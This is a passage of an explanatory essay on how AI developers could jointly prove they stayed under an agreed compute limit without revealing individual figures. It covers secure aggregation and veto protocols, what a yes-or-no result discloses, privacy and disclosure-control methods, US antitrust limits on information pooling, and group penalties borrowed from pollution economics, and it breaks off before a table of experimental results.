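Larger numbers solve this problem. Each developer enters 0 if it stayed below the line and a random non-zero number if it crossed, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum. If A enters 617 and the others enter 0, the sum is 617, so somebody crossed. If C had also crossed and entered 258, the sum would be 875, and B, D and E would still learn only that somebody crossed.

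A sum of zero means nobody crossed, unless the offenders' numbers happen to cancel. With numbers that wrap at 1,000, two offenders would cancel about one time in a thousand. Real systems can use numbers so large that this practically never happens.

A, however, can recognize its own number. If the sum is 617, A knows that the other four kept to the agreement, and if it is 875, A knows that somebody else broke it too. The developers that kept to the compute limit can't tell whether one developer broke it or several. In *PriVeto*, Bag, Azad and Hao call A's extra knowledge the "vetoer's advantage", after votes in which a single objection blocks a decision.

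To fix this, the servers multiply the hidden sum by a random number that nobody knows and reveal only the product. The multiplier is the sum of secret random numbers, one from each developer. Zero stays zero, but any other sum turns into a random number. If the multiplier is 342 and the numbers wrap at 1,009, A's 617 becomes 133. A doesn't know the multiplier, so it can't tell whether the 133 came from 617 or from 875. The numbers now have to wrap at a prime such as 1,009, because at 1,000 a sum of 500 multiplied by 2 would wrap to zero and hide the offense. There is also a tiny chance that the multiplier is zero, which would also hide an offense. *Beyond Yao's Millionaires* (2024) uses the same method to find out which of two secret numbers is larger without revealing anything else about them.

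With the multiplier in place, offenders no longer need to pick random numbers. Brandt's *Efficient Cryptographic Protocol Design Based on Distributed El Gamal Encryption* has each participant enter one of two fixed values and prove in zero knowledge that the entry is one of the two. For the developers, these could be 0 and 1. Fixed values also prevent two offenders from agreeing on numbers that cancel out, such as 617 and 392, which add up to 1,009 and wrap to zero. Five entries of 0 or 1 add up to at most 5, so their total can't reach 1,009.

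The order in which participants answer can also matter. In some protocols they publish disguised answers one at a time, and Bag and colleagues point out that the last participant can work out the result early and then change its own answer. Ding, Emery and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Anonymous Veto Networks*, describe a participant who waits for another's "yes" and then publishes a message that cancels it. Requiring all participants to commit to their answers first prevents both problems.

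A developer could also refuse to answer. In *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority*, Broadbent and Tapp (2007) count silence as a "yes", so no one can block the result by dropping out. Under that rule, an AI developer's broken connection would count as an accusation, so the developers would probably want to allow a second attempt.

### An offender has no wish to say yes

Most of these protocols protect people who want to say yes. A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper introduced one of them by imagining a Galactic Security Council that must decide whether to invade a planet. One delegate wants to veto the invasion but fears punishment from the pro-war faction, and will answer truthfully as long as nobody can trace the answer. But Developer A would much rather say no, and anonymity gives it no reason to be honest.

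A would also learn something by falsely answering "no". If A truthfully answers "yes", the group's answer is "yes" whatever the others did, so A learns nothing about them. If A lies, it learns from the group's answer whether any other developer crossed. But a developer learns nothing extra by lying about a total.

*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) gives a similar example. Two people each enter 0 or 1, and the result is 1 only if both entered 1. Someone who enters 1 always learns the other's entry, while someone who enters 0 learns nothing. The paper's software needs only a description of the calculation to search automatically for the entries that would reveal the most. In an example from *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018), entering 2 reveals little about the target's number, while entering 15 reveals it exactly.

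As with a total, an auditor would have to check A's compute, but would sign a commitment to the 0 or the 1 rather than to the full figure.

### A "no" covers everybody by name

If the answer had been "no", everyone would know that A, B, C, D and E had each used no more than 30 units. Because the list of participants includes all five names, a "no" is implicitly a named claim about each of them.

Official statisticians worry about this kind of result. The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, gives the hypothetical example of a table showing that everyone in a certain place commutes for four hours a day. Readers would learn how long each resident commutes, even though the table names no one.

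Developers would usually welcome a "no" because it clears them, but it can also reveal commercial information, mostly about the largest developers. If outsiders thought A had used between 25 and 45 units, a "no" would narrow this to between 25 and 30. They would learn nothing new about E, because nobody thought E had used close to 30 units. A company that had led investors to believe it was using 40 units might not want them to learn that it had used at most 30.

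Publishing a total alongside the "no" gives away even more. If the group had used 140 units and nobody had used more than 30, any four developers could account for at most 120, so the fifth must have used at least 20. Two seemingly harmless statements would together show that every developer used between 20 and 30 units.

### A "yes" multiplies existing suspicions

A "yes" doesn't name anyone, but people rarely suspect everyone equally beforehand. Suppose they put the chance that A crossed the line at 50 percent, B at 10, C at 5, and D and E at 1 percent each, and that these chances are independent. The chance that nobody crossed it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 42 percent, so the chance of a "yes" is about 58 percent.

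Any developer that crossed would have caused a "yes" by itself. So to update the chance for each developer after a "yes", one divides the earlier figure by 0.58. The developers can do better than this, because each one knows whether it crossed:

| Chance that this developer crossed | Before | After a "yes", to an outsider | After a "yes", to an innocent A | After a "yes", to an innocent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
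| A | 50% | 86% | 0% | 94% |
| B | 10% | 17% | 62% | 0% |
| C | 5% | 9% | 31% | 9% |
| D | 1% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| E | 1% | 2% | 6% | 2% |

For an outsider, a "yes" raises every developer's chance by the same factor, about 1.7, so their order stays the same. If outsiders had suspected all five equally, at 10 percent each, a "yes" would have raised each chance to only 24 percent, and they would have learned very little about who did it. If they had suspected only A, they would have known from a "yes" that it was A.

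In the table, even if A is innocent, a "yes" leaves outsiders 86 percent sure that A broke the agreement. A, in turn, now thinks that B probably did, though B may be innocent too. If A did break the agreement and the protocol includes the secret multiplier, A learns nothing about the others from the "yes".

The chances may not be independent in practice. If A crosses the line and B hears about it, B may decide that it has to cross it too. A "yes" should then raise people's suspicion of B by more than the table shows.

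If there are only two participants and the answer is "yes", one that did not cross the line knows that the other did. Chaum noted the same limit for his dinner table, where two diners can hide from eavesdroppers but not from each other. If four of five developers compare notes and find that none of them crossed the line, they know that the fifth did. A government that can see that A, B and C are all below the line can infer from a "yes" that D or E crossed it, and it will already have a view on which.

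*Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) describes how the same answer can reveal much more to one participant than to others. Three people worth $20 million, $15 million and $17 million ask whether the one with $20 million is the richest. That person initially believes that each of the others has between $10 million and $100 million, which allows 8,281 combinations in whole millions. The answer "yes" leaves only 121. The other two learn much less, because they can conclude only that the first person has at least as much as they do.

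One remedy is for the participants to decide before each calculation whether it is safe. Each participant sets a limit on how certain the others may become about its secret, and refuses to take part if any possible answer would let them exceed that limit. It has to consider every possible answer because, if it refused only when the true answer would exceed the limit, the refusal itself would reveal information about the secret.

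If the developers applied this rule strictly to the compute line, it would block the question every time, because a "no" would leave no doubt about any developer. They could instead apply it only to suspicion of guilt. If A set its limit at 80 percent, it would refuse the question, because a "yes" would raise suspicion of it to 86 percent. Everyone could predict that refusal from the earlier suspicions, so it would reveal nothing new. But the rule would then excuse the developers that the verifier most wants to check.

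### When the alarm is false

So far a "yes" has always meant that somebody really crossed, but auditors make mistakes. Laboratories face the same problem when they pool samples from several people into one test. *Bayesian group testing with dilution effects* gives an example with two people, one with a 5 percent chance of being infected and the other with 10 percent. The test is about 98 or 99 percent accurate. A negative result makes it 99.7 percent likely that both are healthy. After a positive result, there is a 62 percent chance that only the higher-risk person is infected, a 29 percent chance that only the other one is, and a 6 percent chance that neither is.

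False alarms matter more when real offenses are rare. Suppose auditors wrongly report 1 percent of innocent developers as having crossed the line and never miss a guilty one. With the suspicions in the table, only about 3 percent of "yes" answers would be false. If every developer had only a 1 percent chance of crossing the line, about half of the "yes" answers would be false. A verifier that trusts the developers to keep their promises should therefore be slower to believe a "yes" than one that distrusts them, unless the auditing is very good.

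### Counts, maximums and limits on the total

A verifier could ask the group other questions instead:

| Question | Answer in the example | What it gives away | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the total exceed 150? | No | Little about any one developer, unless the total is near the limit | A cap on the whole industry |
| Did any developer exceed 30? | Yes | Suspicion of the likeliest offender, or a clean record for everyone after a "no" | Regular confirmation that everyone is keeping a promise |
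| How many exceeded 30? | One | The number of other offenders, to each offender | Telling a lone offender from a rule that nobody follows |
| What was the largest figure? | 40 | The exact figure of a developer that people can often identify | Seeing how close the leader is to the line |

The limit on the total reveals the least about individual developers and is the least useful for checking them. It can still catch some violations, because a total above 150 would have meant that at least one of the five developers had used more than 30.

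Giving a count instead of a plain "yes" may barely change outsiders' suspicion of A. With the same starting chances, learning that exactly one developer crossed puts the chance that A did at 84 percent, compared with 86 percent after a "yes". B falls to 9 percent, just under where it started, because the count rules out both A and B having crossed. If the count were two, A would be at 95 percent. A count of zero or five would reveal every developer's answer.

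Counting also brings back the vetoer's advantage. An offender that sees a count of one knows it was alone, and a random multiplier can't prevent this, because the count is the result everyone agreed to publish. Broadbent and Tapp have a protocol that reveals only whether the number is zero, one or more than one. A verifier could use it to learn whether there was a single offender, but the offender would learn that too.

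The maximum reveals the most because it is one developer's actual figure. In the example, almost everyone would guess that the 40 units were A's. The leader in the real industry is a little less obvious, since by Epoch AI's estimates either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025. But a published maximum of 2.4 million H100 equivalents would have suggested DeepMind, because no other developer's 90 percent range went that high.

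The way the group computes the maximum can also reveal whose figure it is. Yu, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* that an eavesdropper who reads every message and controls at least one participant can always work out who holds the maximum. If the group computes the median, the middle figure, the eavesdropper learns whether each participant is above it, below it or exactly on it. Yu and colleagues assume that the messages aren't encrypted, so developers should encrypt theirs.

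In exchange, the maximum shows the verifier how near the line the largest developer is, which a yes-or-no answer hides.

Asking for a group's maximum is closely related to asking yes-or-no questions about the group. In Brandt's protocol for finding a maximum, the participants in effect ask, for every possible value, whether anyone reached it. If compute came in whole units from 1 to 100, they would be asking a hundred yes-or-no questions at once.

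A verifier needs far fewer questions if it can choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. It could ask whether anyone used more than 50 units (no), 25 (yes), 37 (yes), 43 (no), 40 (no), 38 (yes) and 39 (yes). These seven answers show that the maximum is exactly 40. When Zinkus and colleagues gave their software a protocol for comparing two people's wealth, it found roughly this strategy by itself. Each comparison revealed only whose number was larger, but 32 comparisons were enough to find any number up to about 4 billion.

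The developers should therefore set the line in the agreement and refuse to answer questions about any other. If the verifier wants a warning before anyone crosses it, the agreement could set two lines, such as 25 and 30 units. A "yes" for 25 and a "no" for 30 would show that the largest developer was close to the upper line, without giving its exact figure.

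## Do noise, rounding and minimum-group rules protect a small group?

Developers worried about what a total reveals could publish something less exact. National statistics offices often do this because a few big firms dominate many of the industries they report on. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that deliberately put errors into the figures from methods that release less detail. Both make the results less useful, so an office has to decide how much risk it will tolerate and then keep as much useful information as it can within that limit. With only five developers, the results may have little useful information left.

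### Adding noise

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much one participant's data can change a published result. A privacy setting, usually written ε (epsilon), determines the limit. When ε is 1, changing one developer's figure can make any particular result at most about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely. The usual method is to add a random number, called noise, to the total.

The noise has to hide the largest change that one developer could make. Suppose the developers agree that none of them could use more than 50 units, so one developer can move the total by at most 50. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest possible change divided by the privacy setting, here 50 ÷ 1 = 50. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2 times the scale, or about 71 units on a true total of 100.

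With that much noise, the published total would be below 50 or above 150 in 37 percent of quarters. It would be negative in about one quarter out of 15. A verifier checking whether the group had stayed under its 150-unit limit would get a false alarm in 18 percent of quarters.

The same noise would distort a large group's total very little. If 200 participants averaged 20 units each, their total would be 4,000, and 71 units of noise would be less than 2 percent of it. The amount of noise depends on how much one participant could change the total, regardless of the size of the group.

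The developers could reduce the noise by counting at most 30 units for each developer. The standard deviation would fall to 42, but A would count as only 30 units, so the total would no longer include A's excess.

They could also accept a weaker guarantee. At a setting of 7, the standard deviation is about 10 units, which a verifier could probably tolerate. But one developer's figure could then make a result more than 1,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Suppose B can estimate C, D and E's figures to within 20 percent, as before, and thinks A is equally likely to have used any amount from 0 to 50 units. B then starts out 40 percent sure that A used more than 30. If the noisy total is 100, B becomes about 50 percent sure at a setting of 1 and about 85 percent sure at a setting of 7. Without noise, B would be certain. Noise that a verifier can tolerate therefore gives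 A some deniability, but not much.

Noise also protects less when similar totals are published repeatedly. If the developers' figures barely changed for 16 quarters, anyone could average the published totals and cut the typical error from 71 units to 18. The noise must also stay secret from everyone, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. The developers would have to generate it inside the secure computation, from random numbers that all of them contribute.

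### Randomised answers

For yes-or-no questions, a group can use randomised response, in which some answers are deliberately false. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) notes that surveys have long used it to estimate what share of a population belongs to a sensitive group. Statisticians typically choose how many people to survey based on how reliable the estimate needs to be, but the developers can't do that because there are only five of them.

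Suppose each of the five developers' answers to "Did you cross the line?" is false 25 percent of the time. Software has to choose which answers to falsify, because otherwise A would say "no" every time. If nobody crossed, the expected number of "yes" answers is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. If only A crossed, it is 0.75 from A plus 1 from the other four, or 1.75. The standard deviation is close to 1 in both cases, so the difference of 0.5 is hard to detect. If the verifier treated two or more "yes" answers as an alarm, the alarm would go off 58 percent of the time if only A had crossed and 37 percent of the time if nobody had.

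A bigger group would make a single offender even harder to detect. With 200 participants, one offender would still add only half a "yes" on average, but the standard deviation would grow to about 6. Twenty offenders would add about ten, which the verifier might notice. Randomised response is good for estimating how common an offense is, but the verifier of an AI agreement wants to know whether it happened at all.

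Secure aggregation already hides the individual answers, so the developers could answer truthfully and add noise once, to the count. With the same privacy guarantee, the estimated number of offenders would typically be off by 1.3 instead of 1.9, which is still more than the one offender the verifier is looking for.

### Two methods designed for small groups

Magrefty, whose MIT thesis identified leaks in SCRAM's totals, also judged existing privacy methods inadequate for small datasets. Magrefty proposed two new methods for SCRAM and argued that they balance privacy and usefulness. Nobody seems to have tried either on AI compute, but simple versions show what the developers would have to give up.

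Integer-binary randomised response turns each number into a series of yes-or-no questions and randomises the answers. The questions could be whether each developer used at least 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 units, with each "yes" counting as 10 units. Even truthful answers would give a total of 90 instead of 100, because B's 25 units would count as 20 and E's 5 as zero. If a quarter of the answers were false, the estimate would typically be off by another 43 units, even after correcting for the expected number of false answers. More questions would make the total more accurate, but each extra answer would reveal more about the developer.

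The other method puts similar values into clusters and publishes summary statistics for each cluster, such as an average. The obvious clusters in the example are B with C, D with E, and A by itself. But a cluster of one would reveal A's figure, and in a cluster of two, each member could work out the other's figure from the average. Putting A with B and C would give the three an average of about 28 units, under the limit of 30. The verifier would then have no sign that A had used 40, and D and E could still work out each other's figures.

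Clustering would probably work better for the 25 firms in SCRAM's later run than for five developers. Five is too few to form two clusters of three, so the only safe cluster is the whole group, and its average reveals as much as the total.

### Wide bands and late publication

Rounding avoids the false alarms that random noise causes. If the group rounded its total to the nearest 50 units, a published figure of 100 could represent any total from 75 to 125. B is sure that C, D and E together used between 28 and 42 units, so it could conclude only that A used between 8 and 72.

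But the protection depends on where the bands begin and end. Suppose the group instead announced whether its total was between 50 and 99 units or between 100 and 149. The true total of 100 is at the bottom of the upper band. B would know that the group had used at least 100 units, and therefore that A had used at least 33, so the band would expose A as surely as the exact total did. The developers can't choose bands that avoid this without first knowing the total.

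Wide rounding bands also hide some growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has recently grown by about 40 percent a quarter. If the whole group grew at that rate, its total would rise from 100 to 196 units in two quarters, and the increase would be visible even after rounding to the nearest 50. But a group that had promised to stop growing could go from 76 to 124 units, an increase of 63 percent, and publish 100 both times.

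Delaying publication protects the commercial value of a figure. If compute grows 40 percent every three months, a developer's compute from a year ago is about a quarter of what it uses now, so rivals would learn little about its current capacity. But B could still work out that A had broken the limit a year earlier, and by then A might have finished training what the limit was meant to prevent. The verifier could receive the total immediately and publish it later, which makes sense if everyone trusts the verifier to keep it secret. Developers who want to know whether their rivals are keeping to the agreement now would still have to wait.

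### How statistics offices decide what to publish

Statistics offices also use simple tests to decide whether a total is safe. *Magnitude tabular data*, the European handbook's chapter on totals from sdcTools, calls these sensitivity rules. Linehan and Dineen cover the three most common ones in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written for Ireland's statistics office. In the table below, X is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ the second largest, and so on.

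| Rule | The total is unsafe if | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | There are fewer than n contributors (often 3) | Safe |
| (n, k) dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ is more than k percent of X | A and B have 65 percent, so safe if n = 2 and k = 75, but unsafe if k = 60 |
| p-percent | X − x₁ − x₂ is less than p percent of x₁ | 35 units are left and the rule requires 4 at p = 10, so safe |

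Statistics Netherlands says that requiring a minimum number of contributors is enough when an office only needs to stop people from working out an exact figure. The other rules also guard against close estimates. *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018) shows that these rules are more similar than they look, because each limits how accurately someone can estimate a contribution.

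The p-percent rule tests how closely the second-largest contributor, who is in the best position to do so, could estimate the largest one's figure. If B subtracts its own figure from the total, 75 units remain. That overestimates A's 40 units by 35, the amount C, D and E used together. At p = 10, the error must be at least 10 percent of A's figure, or 4 units, so the example passes easily.

Yet B knows that A broke the agreement, because B has a good idea of what C, D and E used. The p-percent rule assumes that B has no such knowledge. The American Statistical Association also mentions a pq rule, which allows for it. If B can estimate the others' figures to within q = 20 percent, its estimate can be off by up to 20 percent of 35, or 7 units. That is still more than 4, so the total passes this test too.

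A is 10 units over the limit, so B can tell that A is over it even from an estimate that is off by 7. Statisticians designed these rules to hide the size of a firm's figure, and a statistics office usually has no reason to care whether that figure is above or below a particular limit. The developers could demand a larger margin of error, but they would have to choose it without knowing how far over the limit a developer might be.

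An office can apply these rules because it sees every firm's figure. The developers' servers would have to apply them inside the secure computation, without revealing the figures. If the dominance rule then blocked the release of a total, everyone would learn that one or two developers accounted for most of the compute.

When a total fails, the usual remedy is to leave it out, which works well in a table with thousands of entries. A group that publishes one number a quarter would have nothing left to publish. If it published a breakdown, it would often have to leave out more than one entry. Suppose the 100 units are 55 for research, 25 for customers and 20 for a kind of training that only A and B do. If the group hid only the 20, readers could work it out by subtracting the other two entries from the total, so the group would have to hide one of those as well.

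### Antitrust law has its own minimum-group rules

American antitrust enforcers also care how many firms contribute to a pooled figure, but they want to protect customers from firms that know too much about one another, whereas statistics offices want to protect each firm's secrets.

For nearly three decades, US health care companies could rely on a "safety zone" that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described in 1996. The agencies would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each statistic. No provider could account for more than 25 percent of a statistic, and it had to be impossible to identify any one provider's figures. According to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), the FTC said in 2014 that it applied the same framework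 to other industries.

The five developers would fail because A accounts for 40 percent of the total. By Epoch AI's estimates, five real developers would also fail, but only narrowly, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had slightly more than a quarter of the group's combined capacity.

The safety zone no longer exists. Maniscalco and Dang report in *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges* that the Justice Department withdrew its support in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, a Justice Department official, explained why in a speech summarized in McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*. She said that a third party can make an exchange more harmful, that AI has made old data more valuable to competitors, and that having five participants doesn't guarantee safety, especially if they hold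 much of the market. The leading AI developers in a pool would hold much of their market.

The DOJ and FTC withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). In their request, they acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance. They were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

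Exchanging statistics can still be legal without the safety zone, but companies now have to argue each case on its facts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Withdraws “Safety Zones” for Information Sharing and Other Collaborations* cites Maple Flooring, a 1925 case in which the Supreme Court let a trade association's members exchange statistics on past prices and other matters without identifying customers.

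### What the Agri Stats settlement would allow

The best recent guide to what enforcers will accept is a proposed settlement with Agri Stats, a meat-industry data company. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them detailed reports on one another. The Justice Department and six states sued the company and proposed the settlement in May 2026. *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), in the Federal Register, contains the terms and the government's reasons.

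Agri Stats would have to stop selling its sales reports. It could still publish combined figures on things like production costs, as long as each figure in a report covering half or more of US sales came from at least three processors, with none contributing more than 70 percent. A subsidiary called EMI could keep publishing broader price reports, but any new product category would need at least five processors, none with more than half of the sales. The terms bind only Agri Stats, but other companies can use them as a rough guide:

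| Standard | Minimum contributors | Largest share allowed | Developer A's 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety zone (withdrawn in 2023) | 5 | 25% | Too large |
| Agri Stats' combined figures | 3 | 70% | Acceptable |
| EMI's new price categories | 5 | 50% | Acceptable |

EMI is also an example of an acceptable pool in an industry with few large producers. Three companies process more than half of America's chicken, yet EMI is still allowed to combine processors' invoices into national prices. It doesn't name the contributing processors, and it sells its reports to anyone.

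The settlement also requires that data be at least 45 days old on average, and that at least 90 days have passed since any production decision the data reflect. A quarterly compute total could meet both conditions if the group waited about three months after the quarter ended, provided that enforcers treated decisions about using compute like decisions about producing chicken.

Other terms would be harder for the developers to accept. Agri Stats is not allowed to reveal who contributed to a report or how many did. The government complained that the company's lists of participants had let processors check that their competitors were sharing data too. An AI verifier needs such a list for much the same purpose. Agri Stats is still allowed to estimate what percentage of production a report covers, and a compute pool could do the same. If the pool covered 95 percent of frontier compute, the verifier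 would at least know that some compute was missing.

The government also considers an exchange riskier when competitors trust the figures, for instance because a third party has audited them. So auditing, which makes a pooled claim credible, could also make the government see the exchange as riskier. More fundamentally, the government warns that companies in a cartel can use shared information to find out whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then punish them. Developers would want a pooled claim about a slowdown so they could check whether everyone had slowed down, and perhaps so they could punish anyone who hadn't.

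The evidence of harm is strong for meat but only partly relevant to AI. The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent after processors stopped using Agri Stats. But those processors had received detailed reports on individual companies and plants, sometimes covering product categories with only two participants. A single quarterly compute total reveals much less and contains no prices.

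Making that total public would help. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to meat buyers, and the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief called it a red flag when companies share with their closest competitors information they consider too sensitive for the wider market. A pooled claim that only the developers could see would fit that description.

### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint relies largely on public statements from September 12, when Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make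 their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

They object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't mind if the companies ask Congress or the White House to regulate AI.

This distinction affects a group total and a group yes-or-no differently. A total could pass for an ordinary industry statistic, since people might want to know it even if the developers had agreed to nothing. The question "Did any developer use more than 30 units?" makes sense only if somebody has set a limit of 30. Answering it regularly would be good evidence of an agreement if the developers set that limit, but they would have a much better defense if a government set it. People who win private antitrust cases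 can also collect three times their losses, so companies with millions of subscribers would want to resolve this legal question before publishing anything.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that some AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The headline indicates that the administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official had been more open-minded in September, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

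In November, a business group asked antitrust experts whether AI companies should get special protection if they agree that safety requires slowing down. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another argued that a Supreme Court decision may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If that is right, the developers couldn't defend a pooled claim just by showing that it made AI safer.

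Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A pooled compute total would be a good candidate for one, because the developers could specify who computes it, how old the data are and who sees the result. However, a favorable letter wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, and the department would still want to know what the developers planned to do when the total was too high.

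## What can be enforced when no developer is named?

To fine a developer, suspend its license or cut off its supply of chips, a government needs a finding against that developer that can survive a court challenge. A finding that at least one of five developers used more than 30 units doesn't qualify.

A verifier that has only a group result can still act if it treats all the developers alike. It could inspect all five, tighten each developer's limit, fine them all, or start a pause they agreed to in advance.

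Inspecting every developer does the least damage, because one that kept to the agreement loses only some time and privacy. But E would have to let inspectors in because of something A did, and after a few alarms the inspectors would have seen most of the figures the pool was supposed to hide.

Tightening the limit works badly. Suppose the verifier responds to A's 40 units by telling every developer to use 10 percent less. If they all obey, A drops to 36 units, which is still over the line of 30, while E must cut half a unit even though it was already under that line. If A ignores the order, the other four must cut their use by a sixth, from 60 units to 50, to bring the group's total to 90.

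### Charging everyone for the excess

The best-developed ideas about penalizing a whole group come from the economics of water pollution. When fertilizer from many farms washes into a lake, a regulator can measure the lake's total pollution but can't easily tell how much came from each farm. Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985), an early version of an influential 1988 article, proposed charging every farm according to that total.

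A verifier that sees only a compute total is in a similar position. Suppose a government limits the group to 100 units a quarter, which is exactly what it uses now. Each extra unit is worth $3 million to the developer that uses it, and the penalty is $5 million for each unit over the limit. Developer A then uses 10 more units, which brings the total to 110. The government could charge for this in three ways:

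| Who pays (in $ millions) | A's gain | A pays | Each other developer pays | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, after a named finding | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All five, splitting one penalty | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| All five, each paying the full penalty | 30 | 50 | 50 | 250 |

If the five split the penalty, A comes out $20 million ahead, because it keeps the whole benefit of its extra units and pays only a fifth of the penalty. The other developers have the same incentive. If all five added 10 units, each would gain $30 million and pay $50 million, so all would be worse off than if they had kept to the limit. But a single developer that went back to its old level would save only $10 million in penalties and lose its $30 million gain.

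Segerson's solution is to charge every member for the whole excess. Once the total reaches the limit, each unit A adds costs A $5 million and is worth only $3 million, so A has no reason to overshoot, however many extra units the other developers add.

The government collects five times as much this way as it would from a named fine, and the money has to leave the group. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) argues that when workers share the value of what they produce together, controlling free-riding requires an outsider who can run a scheme in which the workers' payments don't add up to the value produced. If the government returned its $250 million in equal parts, each developer would get back $50 million, and A would have paid nothing for its extra compute.

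Economists have looked for ways to keep the money inside the group. In *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, Rasmusen (1987) analyzed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the team does badly. It can work if the members dislike risk enough. But if the developers drew lots to decide who was spared, A might win, and the other four would then pay the offender.

Letting an outsider keep the money also creates a problem, because the outsider profits when the group breaks the limit. If A overshoots by 10 units, A loses $20 million and the outsider collects $250 million. A dishonest outsider could therefore secretly pay A $25 million to overshoot, and both would gain. The penalties should go to a recipient that can't influence the developers or the audit, which rules out the verifier.

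The government also can't protect the innocent developers by charging a much lower rate, because deterring A requires a rate above the $3 million that A gains from each extra unit. At $3.1 million, an excess of 10 units would still cost each of the other four $31 million. Segerson's formula allows a different rate for each member, so the government could charge E less if extra compute were worth less to E. But it would need to know what compute was worth to each developer, and the developers would have an incentive to understate it.

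EPA's *An Experimental Economics Examination of Incentive Mechanisms for Reducing Ambient Water Pollution*, a summary of research that the US environmental agency funded, notes that for such a scheme to work well, each polluter must know how its own runoff affects the lake. This is easier for AI developers, since each unit A uses adds exactly one unit to the total. It is harder to know what a unit is worth. If A believed that 10 more units would let it finish a model well ahead of its rivals, it might value them at far more than $3 million each and choose to pay the penalty.

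### One fixed sum for everyone

The government can't charge by the unit if it receives only a yes-or-no answer, because the answer doesn't show how far anyone went over the limit. It could instead charge every developer a fixed sum, such as $50 million, whenever the answer is "yes".

Suppose B is considering going from 25 units to 35, over the individual limit of 30. The 10 extra units are worth $30 million to it. If B expects everyone else to stay under the limit, it will too, because crossing would cost it $50 million. But if B expects A to cross, it will have to pay the $50 million whatever it does, so it may as well take the extra compute. The group could settle into a pattern where nobody crosses or one where several developers do, depending only on what they expect of one another.

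A fixed sum also fails to deter large violations. If B went to 45 units, its 20 extra units would be worth $60 million, so exceeding the limit would be profitable even if B were the only offender. Once over the limit, B could add more units without increasing the penalty. The government could raise the sum to $500 million, but E would then owe that much because of B's violation.

A charge per unit doesn't stop one developer from using up what others have saved when the group is below its limit. If B, C, D and E cut back to 50 units between them, A could go from 40 to 50 without anyone paying anything. The government would still get the total of 100 it wanted, but A would get the benefit of the others' cuts. Segerson's original scheme deals with this by also paying every member for each unit the group is below the target. At $5 million per unit, A would then lose $5 million by using up a unit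 that another developer had saved. But the government would have to pay all five developers for each saved unit, a total of $25 million, when the unit was worth $3 million to the developer that gave it up.

### What happened in the laboratory

Nobody seems to have tried group penalties on AI developers, but economists have tested them in laboratories for more than two decades, mostly on students. In *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, Spraggon (2002) tested four schemes, some with fixed sums and some with charges per unit. Well-designed schemes brought the group's total to the target, even when chance affected the result. But none made every individual comply, and people who had chosen the right amount could still face "hefty fines" because of what others chose.

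A later experiment shows how this happens. Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, put participants into groups of six for 25 rounds. In each round, every participant picked a number representing how much they polluted. Higher numbers earned them more, up to a maximum that differed between participants in some groups. If everyone picked their maximum, the group's total would be 600. The target was 150, and every member lost 0.3 for each unit the total was above the target and gained 0.3 for each unit it was below.

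A participant who picked a number d units below the maximum lost 0.002d² in earnings. The 75th unit cost about 0.3, which is what it saved in penalties, so cutting by 75 was the most profitable choice whatever the others did. If all six had worked this out, the total would have been exactly 150.

Spraggon also varied what the participants knew. Some knew how many people were in their group and how much each could earn from polluting. Others knew only the number of people, and the rest knew neither. The table gives the averages:

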